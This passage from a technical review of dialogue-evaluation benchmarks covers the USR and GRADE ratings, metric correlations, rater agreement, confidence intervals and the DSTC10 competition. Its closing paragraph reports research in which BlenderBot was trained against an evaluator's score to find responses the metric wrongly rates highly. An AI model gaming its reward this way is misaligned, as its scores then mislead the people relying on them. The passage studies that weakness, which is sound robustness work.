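The abstract of the USR paper reports turn-level Spearman correlations of 0.42 for Topical-Chat and 0.48 for PersonaChat, and system-level correlations of 1.0 based on only a handful of systems. The 0.42 is the combined evaluator's result, but the 0.48 matches the result for C alone (0.4814). The combined evaluator's PersonaChat correlation is 0.4693. C is part of USR, so the authors may have meant the best result from any part of it, but a reader would assume that both numbers describe the same evaluator.

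The 0.48 is probably not a Spearman correlation either. The paper's main results label 0.4814 and 0.4693 as Spearman, but its appendix labels the same numbers as Pearson. Yeh and colleagues later recalculated several of the other metrics on these ratings, and their figures agree with the appendix. By the appendix's labels, the Spearman correlations on PersonaChat are 0.61 for C and 0.41 for the combined evaluator, so the abstract understates C's by 0.13 and overstates the combined evaluator's by about 0.07. When Yeh and colleagues ran the combined evaluator themselves, they got 0.42 on both corpora.

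### Whether the evaluator is unsupervised

USR stands for "unsupervised and reference-free". Its three scores are unsupervised because RoBERTa was trained only on dialogues, without human ratings. The combined score, however, uses human ratings to set its weights and to choose which of the three scores represents each quality.

Mehri and Eskenazi appear to have tested the evaluator on the same ratings they used to fit the regression. They applied "this same regression" to the automatic scores and describe no separate set of ratings held back for testing. It's unclear whether PersonaChat had its own regression weights or used those from Topical-Chat.

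Reusing the ratings to fit the weights probably did little harm. The regression predicted people's overall scores from their scores for five qualities, without using M, C or F, so the weights couldn't compensate for the evaluator's mistakes. It also fitted only five weights to hundreds of responses.

Choosing the scores is a bigger concern. F was the best match for Uses Knowledge on Topical-Chat, but it was useless on PersonaChat, where C was the best match. Someone applying USR to a new corpus without any ratings wouldn't know which score to use, and the wrong choice could make the evaluation much less accurate.

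A fairer test is to run a fixed version of the evaluator on data that wasn't used to build it. Yeh and colleagues used the version trained on Topical-Chat for all their tests, so its 0.42 on PersonaChat suggests that the method can transfer to a different kind of conversation. On the GRADE data, where raters judged coherence, it reached 0.50 for ConvAI2 contexts but only 0.06 for DailyDialog contexts.

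### How "Interesting" became "engagingness"

Many later papers use the USR ratings under different names. Deng, Tan and colleagues renamed Interesting to "engagingness" and Uses Knowledge to "groundedness". *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the evaluator UniEval, renamed all five specific qualities to naturalness, coherence, engagingness, groundedness and understandability. Both groups state that they changed the names. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) still use all five new names in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, with the original two-point and three-point scales.

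Shared names make it easier to compare results across datasets, and the instructions for Interesting do mention engaging the other person. "Naturalness" and "understandability" keep the original meanings, and "coherence" is a reasonable name for maintaining context, but the other two names are misleading.

The USR raters judged whether a response in someone else's conversation was dull or presented an interesting fact. This differs from "engagingness", which suggests that a response makes someone want to continue the conversation. FED has separate questions for "interesting" and "engaging". A sympathetic question such as "Oh no! What did you do?" may be very engaging, but it presents no fact and would probably get a 2 at most for Interesting. An evaluator that scored it highly for engagingness would agree less with the USR ratings.

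*X-Eval* (2023) widens the mismatch. It defines engagingness as how far a response encourages continued interaction, keeps up interest and stimulates an exchange of ideas or emotions. This definition is sensible, but the USR raters answered a different question. For groundedness, *X-Eval* keeps the wording of the original question about using the fact.

The new name also doesn't reflect how much the ratings depend on length. Deng, Tan and colleagues' evaluator estimates how well the conversation and the fact support each word. Averaging these estimates over a response gave one version a Pearson correlation of 0.18 with the Interesting ratings on PersonaChat. Adding them up instead, which lets longer responses score higher, raised the correlation to 0.53.

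Zhong and colleagues followed this approach in UniEval. For most qualities, UniEval asks a language model a yes-or-no question about the response and calculates

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

which is always between 0 and 1. For engagingness it calculates a score for each sentence and adds them up, so the total has no upper limit. This works on the USR data, where responses are short. UniEval's Spearman correlation with the Interesting ratings on Topical-Chat is 0.61, compared with 0.46 for USR.

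The sum can become absurd with longer responses. *The Oracle Has Spoken* (2025) applies UniEval to Pythia, a family of open language models. The table shows two versions of the 410-million-parameter model, tested on the same dialogue dataset.

| Version | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Understandability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.40 | 0.86 | 14.47 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 3.40 |
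| Final | 0.71 | 0.95 | 6.11 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 1.83 |

The base version is less natural, less coherent and harder to understand, yet its overall score is almost twice as high. The overall score is the average of the other five, so engagingness dominates it. Each sentence can add at most 1 to engagingness, so the base version's responses must have averaged more than 14 sentences to score 14.47. That score mostly reflects how much the model wrote, but a reader who knows only the metric's name would think the chatbot was extremely engaging.

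In the USR data, a groundedness score of 0 means that the response didn't mention the fact. It can be misread as a sign that the chatbot made something up, because people often use "groundedness" for whether a source supports a response's claims. The response "I agree" gets a 0 even though it makes nothing up, and a response that uses the fact well but adds a false claim could get a 1. On PersonaChat, a high groundedness score means only that the chatbot mentioned its persona, not that it was consistent with it.

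## GRADE: crowd ratings of coherence

The USR data contain six kinds of score from a handful of researchers. In the same year, Huang and colleagues asked a much larger group of crowd workers to rate only how coherent a response was with its context. They published the ratings together with an automatic evaluator of coherence called GRADE (Graph-enhanced Representations for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation), and the ratings go by the same name.

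### The ratings

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each survey had five context-response pairs to score from 1 ("not coherent at all") to 5 ("very coherent"), plus one attention-check question. The researchers discarded the surveys of workers who failed the check. That left 11,910 ratings of 1,200 pairs by 217 workers. Each pair has 8 to 10 ratings, and at most 90 pairs have fewer than ten.

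Yeh and colleagues list how the pairs divide between the three corpora:

| Contexts from | Pairs | Chatbots | Average words in context | Average words in response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 600 | 4 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| DailyDialog | 300 | 2 | 24.5 | 10.8 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 300 | 2 | 28.0 | 15.6 |

Every GRADE context is two messages long, so the data are a poor test of whether an evaluator can follow a long conversation. By comparison, the USR contexts average 98 words for PersonaChat and 236 for Topical-Chat.

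*Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) lists only 3,000 ratings for the ConvAI2 pairs, or five per pair. This must be a mistake, because the other two corpora can account for at most 3,000 ratings each, which leaves at least 5,910 for ConvAI2.

Two chatbots responded to contexts from all three corpora: Transformer-Ranker, which picks an existing message, and Transformer-Generator, which writes a new one. For ConvAI2, the researchers added two chatbots that were strong for 2020, BERT-Ranker, which picks a message, and DialoGPT, which writes one. The scores for these four chatbots are spread fairly evenly from 1 to 5. The other two corpora have only two chatbots to rank, so an evaluator's system-level correlation on them can only be 1 or -1.

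### Why these aren't ratings of empathy or persona consistency

The GRADE ratings measure coherence, not empathy in the EmpatheticDialogues part or persona consistency in the ConvAI2 part. A label such as "GRADE-EmpatheticDialogue" in a results table can easily suggest otherwise.

A response can be coherent without being empathetic. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, someone says they gave thanks despite their difficulties, and the chatbot replies, "Thats what you should do." Workers rated this reply 4.10 on average for coherence, although it shows little understanding of what the person went through.

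Asking new raters about empathy would only partly solve the problem. In another example, which reads like an EmpatheticDialogues conversation, one person is nervous about a big exam and the other wishes them luck. The chatbot then replies as the nervous person, who would naturally say thanks, so it makes little sense to ask how well the reply responds to someone else's feelings. New empathy ratings could start with the pairs where the chatbot plays the listener. The existing ratings can test whether a coherence evaluator still works when the conversation is emotional.

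On ConvAI2, workers scored each response against the context alone, so a response that contradicted the persona could still get a 5. The ConvAI2 ratings are useful for testing coherence in small talk between strangers, and they cover the most pairs and chatbots. A researcher studying persona consistency would have to find each conversation's persona in the original corpus and collect new ratings.

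### How the GRADE evaluator works

The GRADE evaluator scores coherence without a reference response. It processes the context and response both as text and as a graph of keywords, then combines the results into a score between 0 and 1.

GRADE processes the text with BERT, the language model on which RoBERTa is based. BERT turns the context and response together into one vector (a list of numbers).

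A rule-based program extracts keywords using their part of speech and how distinctive they are, and each keyword becomes a node in the graph. Huang and colleagues give an example about keeping fit, in which the keywords from the context are "treadmill", "dog" and "outdoors". The response asks whether the other person enjoys eating too, and adds, "My love of eating is why I exercise." Its keywords are "eat" and "exercise".

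The program looks up these words in ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday knowledge in which links join related concepts. Each keyword starts with a ready-made vector from ConceptNet, and the program adds information averaged from ten concepts one link away and ten concepts two links away. It then connects every context keyword to every response keyword, with a weight of

A = 1 / (number of links on the shortest path between them in ConceptNet)

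The paper doesn't include the path lengths for this example, but suppose they were as follows:

| | treadmill | dog | outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| exercise | 1 link, weight 1 | 2 links, weight 0.5 | 2 links, weight 0.5 |
| eat | 2 links, weight 0.5 | 2 links, weight 0.5 | 4 links, weight 0.25 |

Next, the program reduces the weights of keywords that have many strong connections. If d is the sum of a keyword's weights, the scaled weight between keywords i and j is

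Āᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / √((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1))

The weights add up to 2 for "exercise" and 1.5 for "treadmill", so the weight between them becomes 1/√(3 × 2.5), or about 0.37. The same calculation gives 0.20 between "exercise" and "dog", and 0.22 between "exercise" and "outdoors".

The graph attention step lets each keyword gather information from the keywords it is connected to. The program multiplies each scaled weight by a learned score, r, for how relevant the two keywords are to each other, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1:

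shareᵢⱼ = exp(Āᵢⱼ × rᵢⱼ) / Σₙ exp(Āᵢₙ × rᵢₙ)

If r were 2 in all three cases, "exercise" would take about 40% of its information from "treadmill", 29% from "dog" and 30% from "outdoors".

Because the shares always add up to 1, the distances mostly affect how a keyword's attention is split. If all three words were the same distance from "exercise", each would get about a third of its attention, whether that distance was one link or ten. The distances alone therefore do little to penalise a response that is far from the topic. The program has to detect that from the word vectors or from BERT.

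After three rounds of graph attention, GRADE averages the keywords' vectors and joins the result to BERT's vector. A small neural network turns the combined vector into the final score.

Training requires no human ratings. For each of 59,264 context-response pairs from DailyDialog, the researchers selected two wrong responses and trained the evaluator to score the true response higher. If s is the score of the true response and s̄ that of a wrong one, the penalty is

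max(0, s̄ − s + 0.1)

The 0.1 is called the margin. If the true response scores 0.80 and the wrong one 0.75, the penalty is 0.05. Once the wrong response scores 0.70 or less, there is no penalty.

The wrong responses are chosen to resemble the true one. For the first, the researchers searched for messages with similar wording and took one from the middle of the results. For the second, they drew 1,000 random messages, found the five closest to the true response according to BERT, and picked one of those at random. These harder cases should teach an evaluator more than purely random messages, which it can often reject just because they're off topic.

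### How well its scores match the ratings

The table compares GRADE with the best of seven other evaluators on each corpus. Each figure is the average of four correlations, Pearson and Spearman for both Transformer-Ranker and Transformer-Generator. BERTScore and BLEURT both need a reference. BERTScore matches the words of a response to similar words in the reference.

| Corpus | GRADE | Best rival |
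|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 0.294 | 0.284 (BLEURT) |
| ConvAI2 | 0.579 | 0.290 (BERTScore) |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.298 | 0.090 (BLEURT) |

The lead on DailyDialog is too small to mean much. With about 150 pairs per chatbot, each correlation has an uncertainty of about 0.08. The result also depends on the training run. When Huang and colleagues trained the same evaluator five times for a separate experiment, its average correlation was 0.281, slightly below BLEURT's.

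GRADE leads by a wide margin on ConvAI2, even though it was trained only on DailyDialog. The 0.579 figure excludes the two stronger chatbots, BERT-Ranker and DialoGPT, for which GRADE's four correlations average 0.47, compared with 0.19 for BLEURT.

GRADE clearly beats the other metrics on EmpatheticDialogues, mostly because they hardly work there. Yeh and colleagues later tested a stronger competitor, DEB, which needs no reference response and was trained on responses that people wrote to be either relevant or misleadingly irrelevant. DEB's Spearman correlation was higher than GRADE's on DailyDialog (0.36 against 0.25) and EmpatheticDialogues (0.40 against 0.30), but lower on ConvAI2 (0.50 against 0.57).

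### What the graph contributes

Huang and colleagues examined which parts of the evaluator mattered by changing one at a time, retraining each version five times and testing it on the DailyDialog ratings.

| Version | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Full evaluator | 0.281 |
| Without weights based on ConceptNet distances | 0.273 |
| Without information from neighbouring concepts | 0.269 |
| Without the graph | 0.254 |
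| With random wrong responses in training | 0.215 |

Choosing similar wrong responses helped GRADE more than twice as much as using the graph it is named after. Using random wrong responses instead lowered the correlation by 0.066, while removing the graph lowered it by 0.027. The distance weights made a difference of only 0.008, about as much as the full evaluator's results varied between runs. Such a small difference would be expected if the distances only affect the attention weights between keywords.

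Removing the similar wrong responses lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.37 to 0.25 on Transformer-Generator, but only from 0.16 to 0.15 on Transformer-Ranker.

The researchers also used these tests to decide how many neighbouring concepts to include. They appear to have used the same ratings for this choice as for the main DailyDialog result, so that result may be slightly too favourable. This doesn't affect the results on the other two corpora.

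### Where it goes wrong

The response "Thats what you should do" has no keywords, so its graph contained only words from the context. The evaluator's score did not closely match the workers' score of 4.10.

The exam conversation shows a different problem. The chatbot, in the role of the nervous person, replied, "Good luck! Hope you do well," which would have suited the message before last. Workers gave this reply an average of 2.89, but the evaluator scored it too highly because "luck" and "hope" fit the topic.

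*Towards Quantifiable Dialogue Coherence Evaluation* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example from a conversation about booking a flight. The chatbot answers the question "Round-trip or one-way?" with "Round trip or one way trip?" People rated this reply 2.10, while a retrained version of GRADE gave it 4.52.

In both cases, the chatbot used relevant words at the wrong point in the conversation. The keyword graph contains no information about who used a word or when. The formula for the weights also doesn't cover a keyword that occurs in both context and response, since the path from a word to itself has no links and 1/0 is undefined. The paper doesn't explain how the program handles this.

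### Training to rank is not training to score

Huang and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between how they trained the evaluator and how people would use it. Training only requires the true response to beat a wrong response to the same context by at least 0.1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 satisfy this, as do 0.3 and 0.1. A 0.5 in one conversation may therefore not mean the same as a 0.5 in another, yet the benchmark compares scores across conversations. They also attribute the variation between training runs to this mismatch.

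Ye and colleagues, a group that includes four of GRADE's five authors, tried to fix this with an evaluator called QuantiDCE. They trained it to separate three levels of coherence instead of two, then adjusted it using the 300 DailyDialog pairs from the GRADE data. Its Spearman correlation was 0.55 on ConvAI2 and 0.39 on EmpatheticDialogues, compared with 0.50 and 0.34 for GRADE retrained on the same dialogues. QuantiDCE has no keyword graph, so these results are another reason to doubt that the graph is essential.

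QuantiDCE had already reached a correlation of 0.54 on ConvAI2 before it was adjusted to human ratings, and the adjustment added little to that. It may still have brought the scores closer to the raters' scale, which correlation doesn't measure.

### Many crowd workers or a few experts

The USR data contain 11,880 scores and the GRADE data contain 11,910, but the two teams used their scores very differently.

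| | USR data | GRADE data |
|---|---|---|
| Rated responses | 660 | 1,200 |
| Raters | 6 dialogue researchers | 217 crowd workers |
| Raters per response | 3 | 8 to 10 |
| Questions | 6 | 1 |

Individual researchers agreed with each other more than individual crowd workers did. Mehri and Eskenazi report average correlations between raters of 0.56 on Topical-Chat and 0.61 on PersonaChat for Maintains Context, their closest question to coherence. For the GRADE data, Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues estimate 0.38 to 0.45, depending on the corpus. The published scores don't identify the workers, so this estimate assumes that the same group rated every pair.

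Averaging reverses the order. If raters make independent errors and any two of them correlate at r, the average of k raters should correlate with the average of another k raters at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This formula gives 0.86 to 0.89 for ten crowd workers and 0.79 to 0.83 for three researchers. The comparison is rough because the two groups rated different responses, but it shows that many inconsistent raters can produce a steadier average than a few consistent ones.

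A steady average can still be wrong, because averaging doesn't remove errors that most raters share. If most workers check whether a response is on topic but overlook who is speaking, averaging ten ratings won't correct the mistake. Mehri and Eskenazi tried to prevent such problems with detailed instructions, a trial round and a discussion. Instructions alone may not help a crowd, since Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that workers on small tasks tend not to read complex guidelines. In their own study of empathy, how much experts agreed with each other on a question was only weakly correlated (0.17) with how much the crowd agreed with the experts, so a question that is clear to experts may not be clear to a crowd.

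Because workers answered only one question, the ratings also don't show why a response scored poorly. A 2 for coherence could mean that the response changed the subject, repeated a question or made no sense. Asking ten workers all six USR questions about every GRADE pair would have required 72,000 scores.

USR had only six raters, though, so one person's taste can affect a large share of its data. Each USR rater scored about half of the responses if the work was evenly divided, while the average GRADE worker gave 55 ratings, or 0.5% of the total. But because the GRADE scores are anonymous, other researchers can't adjust for strict and lenient workers or study how individuals differ, as Mehri and Eskenazi did.

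Asking many crowd workers one question works well for a quality that people can judge quickly from a short exchange. Raters need training when contexts are long or when they must apply special rules, such as USR's definition of "interesting". A good compromise would be to have experts rate a sample of the crowd's pairs to check whether the crowd is consistently too generous or misses certain faults, but neither benchmark does this.

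A new crowd study would need a different source of workers, because Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026. It would also have to make sure workers weren't getting their answers from a language model, which was hardly a concern in 2020.

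## Measuring agreement and testing an evaluator against the ratings

Whether the ratings come from six colleagues or 217 crowd workers, researchers test an automatic evaluator on them in much the same way:

1. Check how far the raters agree with each other.
2. Average the raters' scores for each response.
3. Run the evaluator on the same responses.
4. Correlate its scores with the averages, at the level of responses, conversations or chatbots.
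5. Work out how uncertain the correlation is.

*SocialPersona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised responses, averages three people's ratings of 30 responses and compares them with the scores of two language models. On coverage, the quality people agreed about least, the models' Spearman correlations with the averages were between 0.52 and 0.58. With only 30 responses, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.76, so the gap between the two models is too small to show which one agrees better with the raters.

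Averaging raters' scores usually works better than taking the median. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people score one response 2, 2 and 3, another 1, 2 and 2, and a third 2, 3 and 3. A good evaluator gives these responses 3, 1 and 2, each matching at least one person's score for that response. A bad evaluator gives them 1, 3 and 4, none of which match. Compared with the medians, the good evaluator has a Spearman correlation of 0 and the bad one 0.87. Compared with the averages, their Pearson correlations are 0.65 and 0.14, which correctly puts the good evaluator ahead.

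### How far raters agree

For the USR data, Mehri and Eskenazi calculated the correlation between each pair of raters and averaged the results. They preferred this to Cohen's kappa because the basic version of kappa treats all disagreements as equal, even though a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1.

Many other benchmarks report Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

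The observed disagreement is the average difference between two people's scores for the same response. The expected disagreement is the average difference between any two scores in the whole set. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance. For numerical scales, researchers often square the differences, so the gap between a 1 and a 4 counts nine times as much as the gap between a 1 and a 2. Alpha also works when raters skip items or rate different numbers of them, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) points out, which makes it convenient for crowd data.

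Unlike correlation, alpha falls when one rater is stricter than another. If one person scores three responses 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 1, 2 and 3, their correlation is 1 but their alpha (with squared differences) is 0.55.

Both measures can be low even when raters almost always agree. Suppose two people judge whether 100 responses are understandable and disagree about four of them. If they call 48 understandable and 48 not, alpha is 0.92. If they call 95 understandable and one not, alpha drops to 0.32, because two people who said "yes" to nearly everything would agree most of the time by chance. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), people comparing chatbot answers agreed 83% of the time, but their alpha was 0.48.

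This explains the lowest agreement in the USR data, a correlation of 0.30 for Understandable on PersonaChat. Raters found about 96% of those responses understandable, so a correlation of 0.30 means a typical pair of raters disagreed on only 5% of them. Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the disagreements to background knowledge, such as whether a rater knew that "cod" can stand for the video game *Call of Duty*.

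Some papers instead correlate each rater with the average of all the raters, which gives much higher figures because the average includes that rater's own score. If any two of three raters correlate at r, and their scores are equally spread out, each rater's correlation with the average is

√((1 + 2r) / 3)

This is 0.58 even when r is 0. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) reports correlations of this kind for three raters and describes the agreement as high. Its 0.74 for overall quality corresponds to a pairwise correlation of roughly 0.33, and its 0.65 for common sense to roughly 0.14. The FED agreement figures were calculated the same way, with five raters.

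### How disagreement limits an evaluator

Even a perfect evaluator couldn't predict raters' random errors, so disagreement limits how high its correlation can be. The limit follows from the formula for averaging raters in the discussion of GRADE. On Topical-Chat, the average pairwise Pearson correlation for Interesting is 0.575, so one average of three raters should correlate with another at

3 × 0.575 / (1 + 2 × 0.575) = 0.80

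This figure, the reliability, is also the share of the variation in the averages that comes from real differences between responses instead of rater error. A perfect evaluator would make no errors of its own, so its correlation with the averages would be the square root of 0.80, or about 0.9.

The table gives the same calculation for all the USR questions.

| Question | Topical-Chat: agreement | Topical-Chat: ceiling | PersonaChat: agreement | PersonaChat: ceiling |
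|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Natural | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Maintains Context | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Interesting | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Uses Knowledge | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Overall Quality | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

The USR evaluator is far below these ceilings. Its Pearson correlation with the Interesting ratings on Topical-Chat is 0.46. Dividing by 0.90 gives an estimated correlation of 0.51 without random error in the ratings, so that error explains little of USR's poor performance.

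The ceilings are estimates that assume all raters are equally reliable and make independent errors, and that the evaluator doesn't share those errors. If most raters make the same mistake, the formula counts it as agreement, and an evaluator that also makes it can come closer to the ceiling. The agreement figures also include the original human messages, which Mehri and Eskenazi left out when they tested evaluators. If raters found those messages easier to agree on, the true ceilings are a little lower.

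*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) gives much lower "upper bounds" of 0.56 on Topical-Chat and 0.61 on PersonaChat for the USR questions with three-point or five-point scales. These figures measure how well a single rater matches the combined ratings, so an evaluator can exceed them by being more consistent than one person. GPT-4o did so on a set of recipes, with a correlation of 0.78 against an "upper bound" of 0.65.

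An evaluator can also agree with people more than people agree with each other and still not be very good. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeats 14 studies in which people labelled texts. In the seven studies with the most human agreement, the average alpha among people was 0.61, and all but one of the language models agreed with people at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the average among people fell to 0.28, and the same models' agreement with people fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. The models matched or beat the human figure in these seven mostly because it was so low.

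Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for items on which people agree. In one of their datasets, five people judged whether one sentence followed from another. The raters' alpha was 0.70, and Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the majority was 0.72, which makes the model look as good as a person. But on the 58% of items where all five people gave the same answer, the model gave a different one 11% of the time, and those disagreements are much harder to attribute to the raters.

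### A perfect ranking of four or five systems

USR's system-level correlations of 1.0 cover only four systems on PersonaChat and five on Topical-Chat, and four of those five are the same chatbot with different settings. Random ranking would give a perfect correlation one time in 24 with four systems, as with F-1, and one time in 120 with five. Mehri and Eskenazi describe USR's lead over the other metrics as significant at the 1% level, but four systems are too few to establish that.

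The Topical-Chat result also depended on luck. Two of the chatbot's settings had average overall ratings of 2.40 and 2.39, so a perfect ranking required the evaluator to order them correctly despite a difference of 0.01. When Yeh and colleagues ran USR again, its system-level correlation was 0.90, the value produced by swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five.

On PersonaChat, six of the 23 evaluators that Yeh and colleagues tested ranked all four systems perfectly. One was RUBER, an older evaluator whose correlation for individual responses was only 0.19. On the DailyDialog part of the GRADE data, the GRADE evaluator put the only two systems in the wrong order, which gave a correlation of -1.

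### The range around a correlation

Turn-level correlations cover many more items but are still uncertain. USR's Pearson correlation with overall quality on PersonaChat was 0.47. The usual way to find its 95% range is to convert it to a scale on which the errors are roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For a correlation of 0.47, z is 0.51. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.065 for 240 responses, so the range for z is 0.51 ± 1.96 × 0.065, or about 0.38 to 0.64. Converting these values back gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.56.

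The real range is probably wider because the formula treats the 240 responses as independent. They come from only 60 contexts, with four responses each, and an evaluator that misinterprets a context may misjudge all four. In the extreme case, the four responses to each context would provide no more information than one, leaving 60 independent items and a range of 0.25 to 0.65.

With resampling, researchers don't have to guess how strong this effect is. A program draws 60 contexts at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the responses to each one, and recalculates the correlation. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results gives the range. To compare two evaluators, researchers should calculate both correlations on each draw and find the range of the difference. This matters for close results, such as USR's 0.42 and METEOR's 0.39 on Topical-Chat, because the correlations of two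 evaluators tested on the same responses tend to rise and fall together from draw to draw.

### Telling people from chatbots

A high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that an evaluator can tell a good chatbot response from a bad one. The tests on the USR data left out the original human messages but kept the new human responses, so people wrote one in five of the Topical-Chat responses. The human responses had an average overall rating of 4.80, compared with 2.46 for responses from the chatbot's four settings.

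Imagine a program that gives every human response a 1 and every chatbot response a 0. If p is the share of human responses, d the difference between the two average ratings, and s the standard deviation of all the ratings, the program's Pearson correlation with the ratings is

r = √(p(1 − p)) × d / s

Here √(0.2 × 0.8) is 0.4 and d is 2.34. On a scale of 1 to 5, the standard deviation can't be more than 2.0, so the correlation is at least 0.4 × 2.34 / 2.0 = 0.47, compared with 0.42 for USR. The program's actual correlation would be higher, because the standard deviation reaches 2.0 only if half the ratings are 1 and half are 5. With a more plausible standard deviation of 1.3, the correlation would be 0.72.

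The problem is smaller on PersonaChat, where the chatbots were better. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.34, below USR's 0.47, although the actual figure could be higher than 0.47.

Correlating scores within each context doesn't solve this, because every context still has one human response. On Topical-Chat, the human response would be about 1.9 points above the average for its context and the chatbot responses about 0.5 below it, so the program could still do well. Researchers have to remove the human responses or correlate scores separately for each source. For GRADE, Huang and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each chatbot.

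Separate correlations also remove the differences between chatbots, leaving the harder test of whether an evaluator can pick out a chatbot's better responses. If the aim is to rank chatbots, those differences matter, so it's better to remove only the human responses. Separate correlations also need more data. With 60 responses from each Topical-Chat setting, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.51.

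### 23 evaluators on ten datasets

The largest comparisons of the older evaluators date from 2021 and 2022. Researchers now mostly use language models as judges, so those scores are out of date, but it is still worth checking for the same failures.

Yeh and colleagues tested 23 evaluators on ten datasets. The table shows Spearman correlations for the USR and GRADE evaluators and for the best evaluator on each dataset. USL-H combines separate checks of whether a response is well formed, relevant and likely. DynaEval represents a conversation as a graph of its messages, and FlowScore tracks how the conversation develops.

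| Ratings | USR | GRADE | Best evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR data, Topical-Chat | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.42 (USR) |
| USR data, PersonaChat | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.52 (USL-H) |
| GRADE data, ConvAI2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 (GRADE) |
| GRADE data, DailyDialog | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 (DEB) |
| GRADE data, EmpatheticDialogues | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.40 (DEB) |
| DSTC6, from Twitter | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.34 (BERTScore) |
| HolisticEval, DailyDialog | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.76 (HolisticEval) |
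| PredictiveEngage, DailyDialog | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 (USL-H) |
| FED, single responses | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.32 (DynaEval) |
| FED, whole conversations | 0.06 | -0.07 | 0.55 (DynaEval) |
| DSTC9, whole conversations | 0.02 | -0.07 | 0.14 (FlowScore) |

Evaluators tended to do best on the ratings released with them. HolisticEval is the clearest example. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.76 on its own data and -0.12 on Topical-Chat. Yeh and colleagues suggest that designers may choose methods and settings that suit their own data, even without training on the ratings.

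But USR and GRADE both did better on the HolisticEval and PredictiveEngage ratings than on their own ratings. Those sets have contexts of only one message and responses from simple, older chatbots, which probably made bad responses easy to detect. The PredictiveEngage set also includes human responses, so part of the high correlation may come from the evaluators telling human responses from chatbot responses. On FED, where the contexts are long and the chatbots stronger, neither evaluator's scores correlated much with the ratings.

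Averaging all the evaluators' scores worked surprisingly well. The average's correlation with human ratings was 0.47 on Topical-Chat and 0.53 on PersonaChat, higher than any single evaluator's. The correlation was only 0.15 on the DailyDialog part of the GRADE data, where most of the evaluators did very poorly.

### The DSTC10 competition

*Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* describes a 2021 competition for evaluators in the tenth Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC10). The organizers, Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, pooled 14 public sets of ratings for development, including the USR, GRADE and FED data, and kept five other sets hidden for the final test. Teams were allowed to tune their evaluators on the public ratings but not to train on them directly.

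The public sets ranged from 125 conversations to 40,000 rated responses. Their agreement figures are hard to compare because some are correlations, others are kappas or alphas, and some describe only the ratings left after the researchers removed outliers. For the two new hidden sets, the organizers took 500 contexts each from Topical-Chat and PersonaChat and collected responses from eight chatbots, ranging from old neural networks to GPT-3. They also included human responses and randomly chosen messages. Four people rated each response, with an alpha of 0.69 after filtering.

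| Team | Average correlation, public sets | Average correlation, hidden sets |
|---|---|---|
| Team 7 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Team 8 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Team 6 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Team 5 (winner) | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Team 1 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Organizers' baseline | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Team 7 led by a wide margin on the public sets but came last on the hidden ones. The organizers don't describe its method. The method may have fitted the public ratings too closely, but the hidden-set score of 0.02 is so near zero that the final submission could also have contained a mistake.

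All nine teams did worse on the hidden sets, which the organizers consider normal for new data. But the organizers' simple baseline did better there, so the hidden sets weren't harder for every evaluator. Tuning on the public ratings probably explains part of the teams' decline. Tests on the USR or GRADE data now have a similar problem, because developers have been using those ratings to choose methods for years.

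The top three teams (5, 8 and 1) each combined several evaluators, which is consistent with Yeh and colleagues' finding that averaging worked well.

Later competitions changed the task. DSTC11 tested whether evaluators still agreed with human ratings in other languages and when a response was paraphrased, according to *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2023). DSTC12 asked teams to score whole conversations on several qualities, using only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, according to *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025).

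### Responses that fool an evaluator

A correlation describes an evaluator's performance only on the kinds of responses in the benchmark. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu and colleagues (2022) looked for other kinds of responses that evaluators would score highly. They trained BlenderBot by reinforcement learning with an evaluator's score as the reward, so the chatbot learned to produce responses that the evaluator rated highly.

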